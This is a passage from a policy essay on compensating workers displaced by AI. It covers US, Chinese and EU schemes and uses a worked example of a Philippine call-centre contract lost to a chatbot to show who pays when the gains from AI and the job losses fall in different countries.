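There is an argument for asking why a worker was laid off, though, because the cause can predict how bad the layoff will be. Danish workers displaced from offshoring firms lost more than other displaced workers, and Leibenluft accepts that trade did unusual damage to some people and places. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's effects will be uneven, so policy should be targeted and adaptive instead of sweeping. An accountant whose whole occupation is shrinking needs help on her first day out of work, while one whose firm lost its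 lease may not need any. A scheme that starts helping people after six months of unemployment will reach the first accountant late.

Compensation can't reach workers quickly if proving why they lost their jobs takes six months. Dropping the need for proof doesn't guarantee speed. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund doesn't require proof of the cause, but a government has to apply on the workers' behalf, and approval takes months. Unemployment insurance is usually faster than either approach because each worker can claim directly.

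Fairness mostly favours the universal design. Leibenluft points out that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more help than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. Kennedy would have answered that the government owes more to people its own policy has hurt. Some of that reasoning applies to AI, because American tax law subsidises data centres. But a tax break for a data centre is much less directly connected to a particular payment agent's layoff than a tariff cut on chairs was to an upholsterer's.

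It is harder to say which design would win more votes. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, cites an October poll in which nearly 80% of Americans said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. Because people are worried about AI in particular, a scheme named after it might pass when a general one would not. But TAA passed that way too, and its survival then depended on the next trade deal. In 1973 President Nixon proposed to phase it out in favour of better unemployment benefits for everyone, and some of TAA's opponents disliked it because they feared it would lead to such benefits.

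Leibenluft suggests using the alarm about AI to improve basic support for all displaced workers, and treating any extra help for those displaced by AI as a supplement. The trade record seems to support this. A furniture worker whose petition for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) failed had only ordinary unemployment insurance. Under Leibenluft's approach, someone wrongly denied the supplement would still have the improved basic support.

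### Commitment, speed and agency

Leibenluft draws three principles from TAA's history. The first is commitment, meaning enough money to match the damage and a programme that politicians don't use as a bargaining chip. The Trade Act of 1974 created a trust fund for TAA that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into operation. Leibenluft suggests a similar fund for AI, perhaps financed by taxes on those who profit most from it. He also thinks officials should include too many people rather than too few, because TAA's administrators put more effort into keeping the wrong workers out than into getting the right ones in.

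On **speed**, he would start the clock when the risk of a layoff becomes high, rather than when the layoff happens, and set a maximum number of days after the layoff for approving help. Workers in occupations at high risk from AI could qualify automatically once they lost their jobs. This would have helped the payment agents, but somebody has to write the list of occupations. When Blinder and Krueger compared measures of which jobs firms could move abroad, the best ones disagreed on a fifth to a third of jobs, and ratings of exposure to AI are no more certain. A generous list would reduce the errors, but the scheme would become nearly universal as the list grew.

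**Agency** means giving workers some control over what happens next. TAA asked people to choose a new career within weeks of losing their old one, when, according to one evaluation, some were still in turmoil. Leibenluft's best example of an alternative is the automation fund that the meatpacker Armour & Company set up in the 1960s through collective bargaining. Labour, management and outside experts ran the fund. Its early efforts struggled, and its leaders changed the mix of retraining, relocation support and government help as they learned what worked.

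Few American workers now have a union to bargain for such a fund. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run jobless benefits and retraining, which would also help them recruit members. Unions filed many TAA petitions and helped members claim benefits. But under this plan, an unemployed person who dislikes unions would have to deal with one to get a public benefit, and employers would fight the plan because it would help unions recruit. Large training vouchers would give workers more choice, but Leibenluft warns that weakly regulated for-profit colleges have a long record of poor results.

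In November 2026 Equitable Growth, the think tank that published Leibenluft's paper, followed it with *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*. The new paper argues that nobody knows how fast or how large the job losses will be, but that this is no excuse for failing to enact policies that can help workers today. TAA is an awkward precedent for acting early, because Congress created it almost 40 years before the China shock and it still wasn't ready. But it failed more because of narrow rules and unstable funding than because of when it was created. A government that waits until the losses are obvious will have to hire caseworkers while claims are arriving.

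### Wage insurance when an occupation shrinks

The American wage insurance scheme got older workers back to work about three months sooner, but it helped only a small number of people, who competed with many others for ordinary vacancies. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* cites a Brookings estimate that 6.1 million American clerical and administrative workers are highly exposed to AI and would struggle to find new jobs. That is about 200 times the number who had received wage insurance by 2021. If even a tenth of those 6.1 million were looking for work at once, a subsidy that made each of them search harder would partly just help some get jobs that others among them would otherwise have taken.

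The payments also don't last long. Suppose a 52-year-old claims clerk who earned $45,000 can now find only a $30,000 job. Under the old rules she would get half the gap, $7,500 a year, until she reached the $10,000 limit after 16 months. If her occupation has shrunk for good and she works until 65, she loses $195,000 in wages, and the scheme replaces about 5% of that. Paying half the gap until she retired would cost $97,500.

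Wage insurance suits scattered layoffs in a healthy job market, the pattern the Economic Innovation Group expects from AI. It is a poor fit if AI displaces workers faster than that. It also does nothing for someone who keeps her job at lower pay, unless the law changes to cover her.

### Training for jobs that may change too

Research on training has become more encouraging since the early TAA evaluations. Leibenluft cites evidence that sectoral programmes, which train people for a particular local industry in partnership with its employers, have large and lasting benefits. The programmes combine job skills with practical support and help in finding a job. But they work only where employers are hiring, and it is hard to know where that will be in two years.

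Suppose the call centre had closed in January 2023 and one of the agents had enrolled in a two-year programming course. She would have graduated just as companies that had bought GitHub Copilot were hiring about 40% fewer junior engineers. A nursing course would probably have served her better, but few advisers in 2023 would have warned her against programming. Heck told the Senate committee responsible for labour that as AI changes what people do in a job, it will also change how they move from one job to the next. Clerks who used to become supervisors after five years may no longer be able to.

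Short courses leave less time for AI to change the work people are training for, but in Hyman's TAA results, the gains from training lasted only in states where training was long. One possible compromise is to offer longer courses for work that AI seems unlikely to take soon, such as care or the building trades, though not every former call-centre agent will want to do that work.

China shows the risk of training people for jobs that AI creates. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) reports that the state promotes retraining workers as AI trainers and as data annotators, who label the examples that AI models learn from. Some social media users say that these jobs are repetitive and badly paid, and that employers don't value the certificates.

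### Advance notice and New York's question about AI

US federal law already requires employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and New York requires 90. According to Dunn, the state's law applies to employers with at least 50 workers when a layoff affects a third of the workforce or at least 250 people at one site. Employers must notify the workers, their union and local officials.

Advance notice of layoffs costs the government almost nothing, and it could remove most of the delay that hurt TAA applicants. If the Ohio call centre had been in New York, its workers would have had 90 days' notice. TAA investigations took 32 days on average, so one of that length that began on the day of the notice would have finished 58 days before anyone lost their job. Dunn suggests that a state could go further and enrol workers in benefits automatically when they receive a notice, with no petition.

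In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul directed New York's labour department to add to the form a checkbox that employers must tick if AI caused the layoff. New York was the first state to ask. Officials can learn little from these filings about how many workers AI displaced. The call centre, for example, would send one notice for 200 workers, of whom AI displaced 100. If officials added up the workers on ticked notices, they would record either 200 or none, depending on how the company's lawyers interpreted the question.

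Employers also have reasons to answer inaccurately. Some won't want the publicity, while others may want investors to think they are using AI well when they are losing customers. New York's count would therefore be weak evidence of how many jobs AI is destroying, whether it is high or low. The form also misses smaller cuts and hiring freezes. An employer that replaces 150 of the 600 people at its only site with software has cut a quarter of its workforce, which is below both thresholds.

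The notice is therefore more useful for starting aid than for measuring AI's effect on jobs. A benefit that started with the notice, regardless of the checkbox, would help all 200 agents.

### Longer unemployment benefits

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Blake reports that a bill Senator Ron Wyden released in October 2026 would allow up to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. Such a rule works well in a recession, when jobs are scarce everywhere. It would not have helped much in the China shock, because overall American unemployment stayed low for years while the furniture towns lost their factories. The rate could also stay low if AI steadily displaced workers in a few occupations. Tying longer benefits to how long people in an occupation take to find work would suit that case better, though officials would need good data on occupations.

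Longer benefits and wage insurance make more sense together than either does alone. If benefits lasted longer, the government would save more by getting someone back to work early, so wage insurance would be more likely to cover its own cost.

None of this makes up for a permanent loss of pay. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well. Unemployment insurance supports workers while they search for a job, so it stops when the clerk takes a $30,000 job after ten weeks, even though the loss in pay continues.

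### What China and the US Congress have proposed

On 23 October 2026, the same day that Wyden released his bill, China's State Council published guidelines on AI and employment. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that officials are to assess the risk to jobs before they approve high-impact AI projects. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, the government wants AI to go first to dangerous work and to industries short of staff. It encourages companies to warn employees when they introduce AI on a large scale, and it calls for job placement, training and full, prompt payment of unemployment insurance to those who qualify.

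This goes further than TAA or the European fund because it tries to slow the displacement as well as compensate workers for it. Farquharson describes the instruction that local governments be careful about AI in labour-intensive industries as a new step for such a senior body. Chinese courts had already ruled that companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them with AI, according to an April headline in Caixin.

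Its success is doubtful. The same government is promoting AI across the economy, and the rules on notice only encourage companies to act. The Chinese economists Farquharson surveyed see a funding gap for retraining and doubt the state has the revenue for much broader social security. One warned that reform could take ten to twenty years. Some have proposed "skills accounts" that the state, employers and workers would pay into, and a tax on monopoly profits from AI, but others fear the tax would discourage firms from upgrading.

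In the United States, GovAI counted six bills on AI and the labour market between March 2025 and March 2026. They would mostly collect data and support training. Later proposals are more ambitious about money:

- The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced, would create a national board to support training in response to AI.
- Supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, whom the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes, describe an AI Horizon Fund for training and a stronger safety net, with the industry paying.
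- A House bill would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that models process. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the money would pay for work in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

Wyden's bill is the closest to what Leibenluft recommends. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes national minimum standards for unemployment insurance and a jobseeker's allowance for people who don't qualify for it, such as gig workers. A Transition Wages programme would also support people displaced by AI for up to 26 extra weeks while they retrain. A separate bill would tax data centres to help pay for assistance to workers.

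The Transition Wages part raises the call centre problem again, because the payment agents would have a claim and the billing agents might not. Both groups could get the improved unemployment insurance. With Democrats in the minority in the Senate, Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to pass.

### Whether AI needs a scheme of its own

Some of the strongest objections to special compensation come from people who want to do more for workers. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) describes its alarm about AI and jobs as "pretty low" and treats AI, until proven otherwise, as another of the technological shocks the economy often faces. It argues that technology threatens workers because they have too little bargaining power, and that the best AI policy is to give them more. The institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* therefore aims to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason".

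The evidence on hiring so far gives this view some support. Measured displacement is small, and a fund for workers displaced by AI would have trouble finding many to compensate. GovAI warns that overreacting could waste resources, but that underpreparing could leave workers without support. A separate GovAI brief, *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, recommends exploring an automation adjustment assistance programme that could grow if job losses do. That would be sensible insurance if the programme could start small and expand quickly, which TAA never managed for long.

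Compensation could also become an excuse for not preventing layoffs, as Leibenluft thinks TAA did. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, makes a related complaint about universal basic income and "AI dividends", which would share AI's gains equally. He argues that basic income in particular was a plan for living with permanently higher joblessness, and that the goal should be full employment. The bill to tax tokens and pay for jobs in care and construction is closer to what he wants, although a government that has never run such a programme at scale might take years to fill the jobs.

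The case against a special scheme is convincing on eligibility but weaker as a reason to wait, since better unemployment insurance would help displaced workers even if AI turned out to matter little. Sperling's argument is strongest for graduates whom employers never hired. They have no old wage to insure and no layoff notice, and most of the schemes in this section would pay them nothing, but a government that kept demand for workers high might get them jobs.

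## Who pays when the gains and the job losses are in different countries

The schemes that American and Chinese lawmakers have proposed would pay only people in their own countries. If an American company stops sending its calls to Manila, the agents there depend on the Philippine government, which cannot tax the company's savings.

### Where the money goes when a contract shrinks

According to the blog Under Development, the Philippine outsourcing industry earns $40 billion a year, or about $21,000 for each of its 1.9 million workers. Their average pay in 2021 was roughly $9,000.

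Suppose an American insurer pays a company in Manila $21 million a year for 1,000 agents, who earn $9,000 each. The insurer then buys an AI system that handles four-fifths of the queries. It keeps 200 agents for $4.2 million a year and pays an American AI company $3 million. Assume that Philippine taxes on the agents' pay and spending come to 15% of their wages, and that the Manila company's profit is 10% of its revenue.

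| Who gains or loses | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Insurer, and any customers it passes the saving to | +$13.8 million |
| AI company's revenue | +$3.0 million |
| Agents' pay after tax | −$6.1 million |
| Philippine taxes on that pay | −$1.1 million |
| Managers, landlords, power companies and other suppliers in Manila | −$7.9 million |
| Manila company's profit | −$1.7 million |

The gains and losses are both $16.8 million a year because they are the same money going to different people. The world as a whole gains only if the 800 agents, and the offices they used, go on to produce something else. If they don't, the Philippines is $16.8 million a year poorer.

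If all 800 agents found jobs paying about $6,000 a year, roughly the average in Philippine administrative and support services, each would lose $3,000 a year. Together they would lose $2.4 million a year. The insurer could make up that loss and still keep $11.4 million.

Most of the new tax revenue would go to the United States. If the insurer kept the whole saving as profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would bring in $2.9 million a year, more than enough to replace the agents' lost pay. The Philippine government would lose $1.1 million a year in taxes on wages while 800 more people might need its help.

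### When a country buys AI for its own customers

A Philippine bank that replaces its own agents with a foreign chatbot also sends money abroad. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models what happens to a small economy when many of its companies do this.

The model works as follows.

1. The economy has three kinds of work: goods and services that it can export, called tradables; local services, such as bookkeeping for local shops; and work that only people can do, such as care.
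2. Companies give tasks to foreign AI agents when these cost less than staff.
3. Displaced workers look for other jobs, and wages fall until they reach the lowest level that people will accept. Any further displacement leaves people without paid work.
4. The country has to pay for the agents in foreign currency, which only tradables earn.

When trade balances, national income is

E = (1 − μ_T) × Y_T / (γ_T + γ_N × μ_N)

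Y_T is the output of tradables, and γ_T and γ_N are the shares of household spending that go to tradables and to local services. μ_T and μ_N are the shares of each sector's revenue that go to foreign AI companies.

In Brazil's accounts for 2014, households spent 36.4% of their money on tradables and 35.4% on local services. Suppose that foreign AI agents take over a quarter of the tasks in local services and none in tradables. Local-service companies spend about half their revenue on tasks, so about 12% of that revenue now goes abroad. The share of household spending that goes to tradables or foreign agents rises from 36.4% to 40.8%, and national income falls by about 11% unless Brazil produces 12% more tradables. Without that increase, Brazil pays for the agents by exporting tradables that its own people would have consumed.

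Lower income does not necessarily make people worse off, because local services also become cheaper. Levy Yeyati therefore also calculates value added at constant prices, which is what the country produces minus what it buys from foreign AI companies, with price changes removed. The result depends on how the AI company and its customer split the saving:

price of the agent = ζ × cost of a person + (1 − ζ) × cost of running the agent

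ζ is the supplier's bargaining share. At zero the customer keeps the whole saving, and at one the supplier takes it all.

With Brazil's figures, more AI in local services raises value added only if the agent's price is below about 14.5% of what a person costs. A supplier with a bargaining share of 0.2 charges at least 20% of that cost, even if the agent costs almost nothing to run. A share above about 0.15 therefore rules out any gain. For tradables, only a share above about 0.66 does so, because an exporter with lower costs sells more abroad and earns the foreign currency to pay for its agents. The next table applies this to a task that costs $10 when a person does it.

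| Supplier's bargaining share | Lowest price for the agent | Effect of more AI in local services | Effect of more AI in tradables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $1 | Can raise value added | Can raise value added |
| 0.30 | $3 | Lowers it | Can raise it |
| 0.70 | $7 | Lowers it | Lowers it |

The 0.15 threshold comes from a model, and nobody has measured the real bargaining share of AI companies. The threshold is about 0.17 in Mexico, and other choices of year, industry grouping and labour data put it between 0.14 and 0.30 in the two countries. Competition between AI companies would keep their share low if customers could switch easily.

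The result also depends heavily on step 3. As long as wages can still fall and everyone finds other work, adoption that saves money raises value added. In countries where people can fall back on informal work, such as street selling, wages may fall a long way before they stop, so the model is probably too pessimistic about the early years of adoption. The displaced workers would still lose pay.

As companies stop employing people for a task, the country loses the skills to do it, so returning to human work later becomes more expensive. Suppose a person costs $10, the agent costs $1 to run, and the supplier takes 30% of the $9 saving, so it charges $3.70. If lost skills raise the cost of a person to $15, the supplier can charge $5.20 when the contract is renewed, although the agent costs no more to run.

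The Philippines would have to pay for imported AI partly with its outsourcing exports, and chatbots may push down the price of outsourcing. With Brazil's figures, the model implies that a 1% fall in all export prices reduces national income by about 2.4% once wages have stopped falling. A fall in the price of outsourcing alone would do less harm.

### Sugar, bananas and IMF loans

Rich countries have occasionally paid for harm their trade policies caused abroad. The European Union used to buy sugar from former colonies of its member countries at a guaranteed price, usually far above the world price. In 2006, it began cutting that price by 36%, from about €520 to €335 a tonne for raw sugar. Eighteen African, Caribbean and Pacific countries had been selling about 1.3 million tonnes a year under the guarantee, so the full cut cost them roughly €240 million a year.

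The EU set aside €1.244 billion to help the sugar-exporting countries adjust between 2007 and 2013. That is about €178 million a year, or nearly three-quarters of their annual loss. But laid-off cane cutters had no claim on the money. According to the European Commission's *Mid-Term Evaluation of AMS in Belize (2015)*, each country drew up its own adaptation strategy and submitted it to the Commission. Results for workers therefore depended on their governments. Mauritius, one of the largest recipients, cut its sugar mills from eleven to four and offered workers cash and land to leave the industry.

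Trinidad and Tobago's state sugar company laid off about 9,000 people in 2003. EU aid began about four years later and went into the government's general budget. Sykes and Seepersad's *Evaluation of the European Union Budget Support Programmes* (2017), which covers the aid for 2007 to 2013, appeared ten years after the aid began. In Eswatini, Landell Mills' *Final Evaluation* (2021) of the sugar programmes appeared 15 years after the price cuts began. These evaluations came too late to help the EU correct mistakes while the first displaced workers still needed help.

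Banana growers also waited for aid. In December 2009, the EU agreed to lower its tariff on Latin American bananas, which reduced the advantage of African and Caribbean growers, who paid no tariff. The first cut took effect at once, but the law that provided €190 million for ten affected countries passed only in December 2011, after the European Parliament and the member governments argued over Parliament's powers to supervise the spending.

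The EU had reasons to pay that an American insurer lacks. It had made the decision that caused the harm, it had longstanding treaties with the countries concerned, and it already had an aid budget. The first reason is Kennedy's argument from responsibility, applied to foreigners. The EU did not need to find out who gained from cheaper sugar, because the money came from general taxation. No government makes a decision comparable to the EU's when thousands of separate companies buy chatbots.

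The International Monetary Fund (IMF) offered loans instead. Its Trade Integration Mechanism, created in 2004, was for countries that ran short of foreign currency because other countries had opened their markets to competitors. Only Bangladesh, the Dominican Republic and Madagascar used it. Bangladesh borrowed about $78 million to prepare for the end of textile quotas in 2005, but its clothing exports then grew. Such a loan can help a country through a sudden fall in exports. But if the fall is permanent, the country that lost the income has to repay the loan from what remains.

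### Taxing imported AI

A government can usually tax what people and companies in its territory buy. The Philippines could therefore tax a Manila bank's purchase of an American chatbot, but not the Ohio insurer's purchase, which takes place in the United States.

In Levy Yeyati's model, the foreign supplier pays much of such a tax, because the tax shrinks the saving that the two sides bargain over. With a 10% tax on the agent that costs $3.70, the supplier's price before tax falls to $3.43, and the bank pays $3.77 including tax. The government collects 34 cents, 27 from the supplier and 7 from the bank. The calculation assumes that the bank buys as much AI as before and that the cost of a human agent does not change.

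If Filipino companies spent $1 billion a year on imported AI, a 10% tax would raise about $100 million, enough to cover a $3,000 loss for each of 33,000 people. The Philippines already charges 12% value-added tax on digital services from foreign suppliers, under a law passed in 2024. But businesses that charge their own customers this tax can usually deduct what they pay, so it would barely change what the bank pays for its chatbot. A special tax on AI would have more effect but also raise costs for Filipino companies that use AI to win customers abroad. Levy Yeyati's results suggest exempting exporters, since they gain from AI over a much wider range of prices.

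A country that taxes American technology also risks retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A country that sells most of its outsourcing services to American clients could lose more from such a dispute than it would collect in tax.

### Sharing the profits

The most developed plan for sharing profits between countries is one that governments negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It was not designed for AI, and it covers companies with more than €20 billion in revenue. A quarter of each company's profit above 10% of its revenue would become taxable in the countries where its customers are.

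Suppose an AI company has revenue of $100 billion and a profit of $30 billion.

- Profit above 10% of revenue: $20 billion.
- A quarter of that, taxable where the customers are: $5 billion.
- Philippine share, if 0.5% of sales are there: $25 million.

Even if the Philippines taxed its share at 25%, it would collect only about $6 million. The plan also suits this purpose poorly because it divides profits by where customers live, not where people lose their jobs. The insurer's spending on AI would therefore count as an American sale. The plan cannot take effect without the United States, which disowned the wider tax deal in January 2025.

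AI companies could also promise in advance to give away part of their profits if these ever reached a noticeable share of world output, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 with their "windfall clause". A company may agree to this because it probably won't have to pay and the promise improves its reputation. But the clause would do nothing for people who lose their jobs while AI profits are still of an ordinary size.

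The simplest source of money in the example is the insurer. Its contract could require it to pay the agents severance if it leaves early. Three months' pay for all 800 would cost $1.8 million, about 13% of the insurer's first-year saving. This would need no new tax or treaty, but the Manila company would have to persuade the insurer to accept the clause while rival suppliers offered contracts without it. If the Philippine government required the clause in every outsourcing contract, Filipino suppliers could not undercut each other by leaving it out, though clients could still go to India or South Africa.

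### Aid and national insurance

The US government can tax both the insurer and the AI company, and it could pay Manila's agents through foreign aid. American workers would object, with some justice, since payment agents laid off in Ohio get no special help either. The United States is also less able to deliver such aid since it closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025. Other donors might pay for reasons such as preventing a debt crisis or keeping an ally, but aid would then depend on a country's importance to the donor instead of the country's losses.

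The affected country's own social insurance is the only arrangement in which the same government has both the power to tax and a reason to pay. In the Philippines, workers who lose their jobs can get half their insured monthly pay for up to two months, or at most one month's pay. Employers also owe severance. The minimum is a month's pay for each year of service when jobs are cut because of redundancy or labour-saving machinery, and normally half that when they are cut to prevent losses.

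An agent who earned $750 a month and worked for three years would get $2,250 at the higher rate and $1,125 at the lower one. The Manila company in the example didn't install the chatbot and has just lost four-fifths of its contract, so it has a strong reason to describe the layoffs as preventing losses. Severance at the higher rate for all 800 agents would use up almost all of the $2.1 million annual profit it made on the whole contract.

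The state could pay instead, but AI could weaken its finances at the same time. If national income fell by 11%, as in the Brazilian example, support that used to cost 5% of national income would cost 5.6%, even with no new claimants. Levy Yeyati finds that universal grants and out-of-work benefits both become harder to afford as income falls, and that out-of-work benefits also cost more because more people claim them.

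Insurance tied to formal jobs would miss many of the people harmed. Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, cite evidence that automation in Chile after the pandemic affected informal employees three times as much as formal ones. They recommend bringing more workers into formal employment, along with training, internet access and better delivery of benefits. People who never get hired would also get nothing, and their number may be growing. Under Development reports that the Philippine industry added 80,000 jobs in 2025, down from 135,000 in 2023.

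The sugar aid suggests a way to combine foreign money with national insurance. The aid depended on what each government chose to do, and Trinidad's workers had lost their jobs years before it arrived. If a country already had a scheme that paid displaced people directly, donors could add money to it when exports fell, and workers would have a claim under their own country's law. A development bank could also agree the terms of a loan in advance. These arrangements would deal with the delay, though they would not make the winners pay.

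### Restricting calls instead of compensating workers

American politicians have mostly responded to overseas call centres by trying to bring the work home. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American phone and cable companies. Under the proposed rule in the FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), these companies would have to:

- limit the share of customer calls that foreign call centres handle, perhaps to 30%;
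- tell customers at the start of a call that the agent is abroad, and transfer them to the United States if they ask;
- make sure that foreign agents are proficient in "American Standard English", possibly including its idioms and culture;
- handle passwords, bank details and similar information only in the United States.

The rule would cover internet service from these companies but not insurers or banks. The commission's chairman complained of security risks and confusing service in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) and wrote, "It is time for this offshoring to end".

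A separate Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would reach more kinds of company. Employers would have to give the government 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work abroad, according to *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), from Senator Gallego's office. The government would put them on a public list, and they would be ineligible for new federal grants and guaranteed loans for five years. A company that had already received a grant would owe 8.3% of it each month, or about $1 million a month on a $12 million grant. For a company that received no federal money, the main penalty would be damage to its reputation.

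Limits on foreign call centres could speed up the use of AI. A phone company that had reached its cap could not send extra calls to Manila, so it would accept a worse chatbot. In the earlier payment-query example, the highest chatbot failure rate worth accepting would rise from 36% to 60%. The Filipino agent would lose the work without any American gaining it. The Senate bill partly guards against this by letting customers ask for a person in the United States instead of a machine. But its list of employers that move calls abroad would leave out those that gave the same calls to software.

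Neither measure would compensate the agents who lost their jobs. If jobs did return years later, they would go to whoever applied, and the trade record gives little reason to expect that the same agents would be hired.

The Philippine industry's association and American business groups answered the FCC in a position paper in May 2026. According to GMA News' *Philippine BPO group pushes back on US plan*, they called the cap arbitrary and argued that the quality of service depends on training and supervision, not location. They added that overseas suppliers must already meet the same standards as American ones or face penalties. The FCC justifies the rule both by poor service and by the need to create American jobs, and these objections are reasonable against the first justification but less so against the second. INCOMPAS (2026), an association of American communications companies, argues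 that the FCC has no legal authority for such rules and that they would raise prices for consumers.

The Philippine ambassador in Washington has lobbied members of Congress to exempt the country from the Senate bill, according to Medilo's *US FCC proposal to curb offshore call centers rattles Philippine BPO workers* (2026). In October 2025, a congressman from Cebu, where outsourcing is a large employer, filed a resolution calling for immediate talks with the US, according to BusinessWorld's *House resolution seeks US talks to discuss call center reshoring* (2025). An exemption would protect Filipino agents partly at the expense of Indian agents, who compete for the same contracts.

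India's outsourcing business is larger, with estimated revenue of $59 billion in the year to March 2026. Nasscom, the country's technology industry association, wrote to the FCC in May that the rules would raise costs for customers and reduce service in languages other than English (Larkin 2026, *India-Based Call Center Group Pushes Back Against Proposed FCC Rules*). The FCC had set no date for a decision when its comment period closed in June.

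Both countries' industries are asking for access to American customers, which is worth far more to them than compensation. In the invented contract, access brings $21 million a year to Manila, while replacing the agents' lost pay would cost $2.4 million. But an exemption from American rules would not stop an American client from buying a chatbot. The Philippine labour group CTUHR, in *US call center bill a threat to Pinoy BPO employees*, sees both the bill and AI as threats to agents' jobs and wants the government to prepare.
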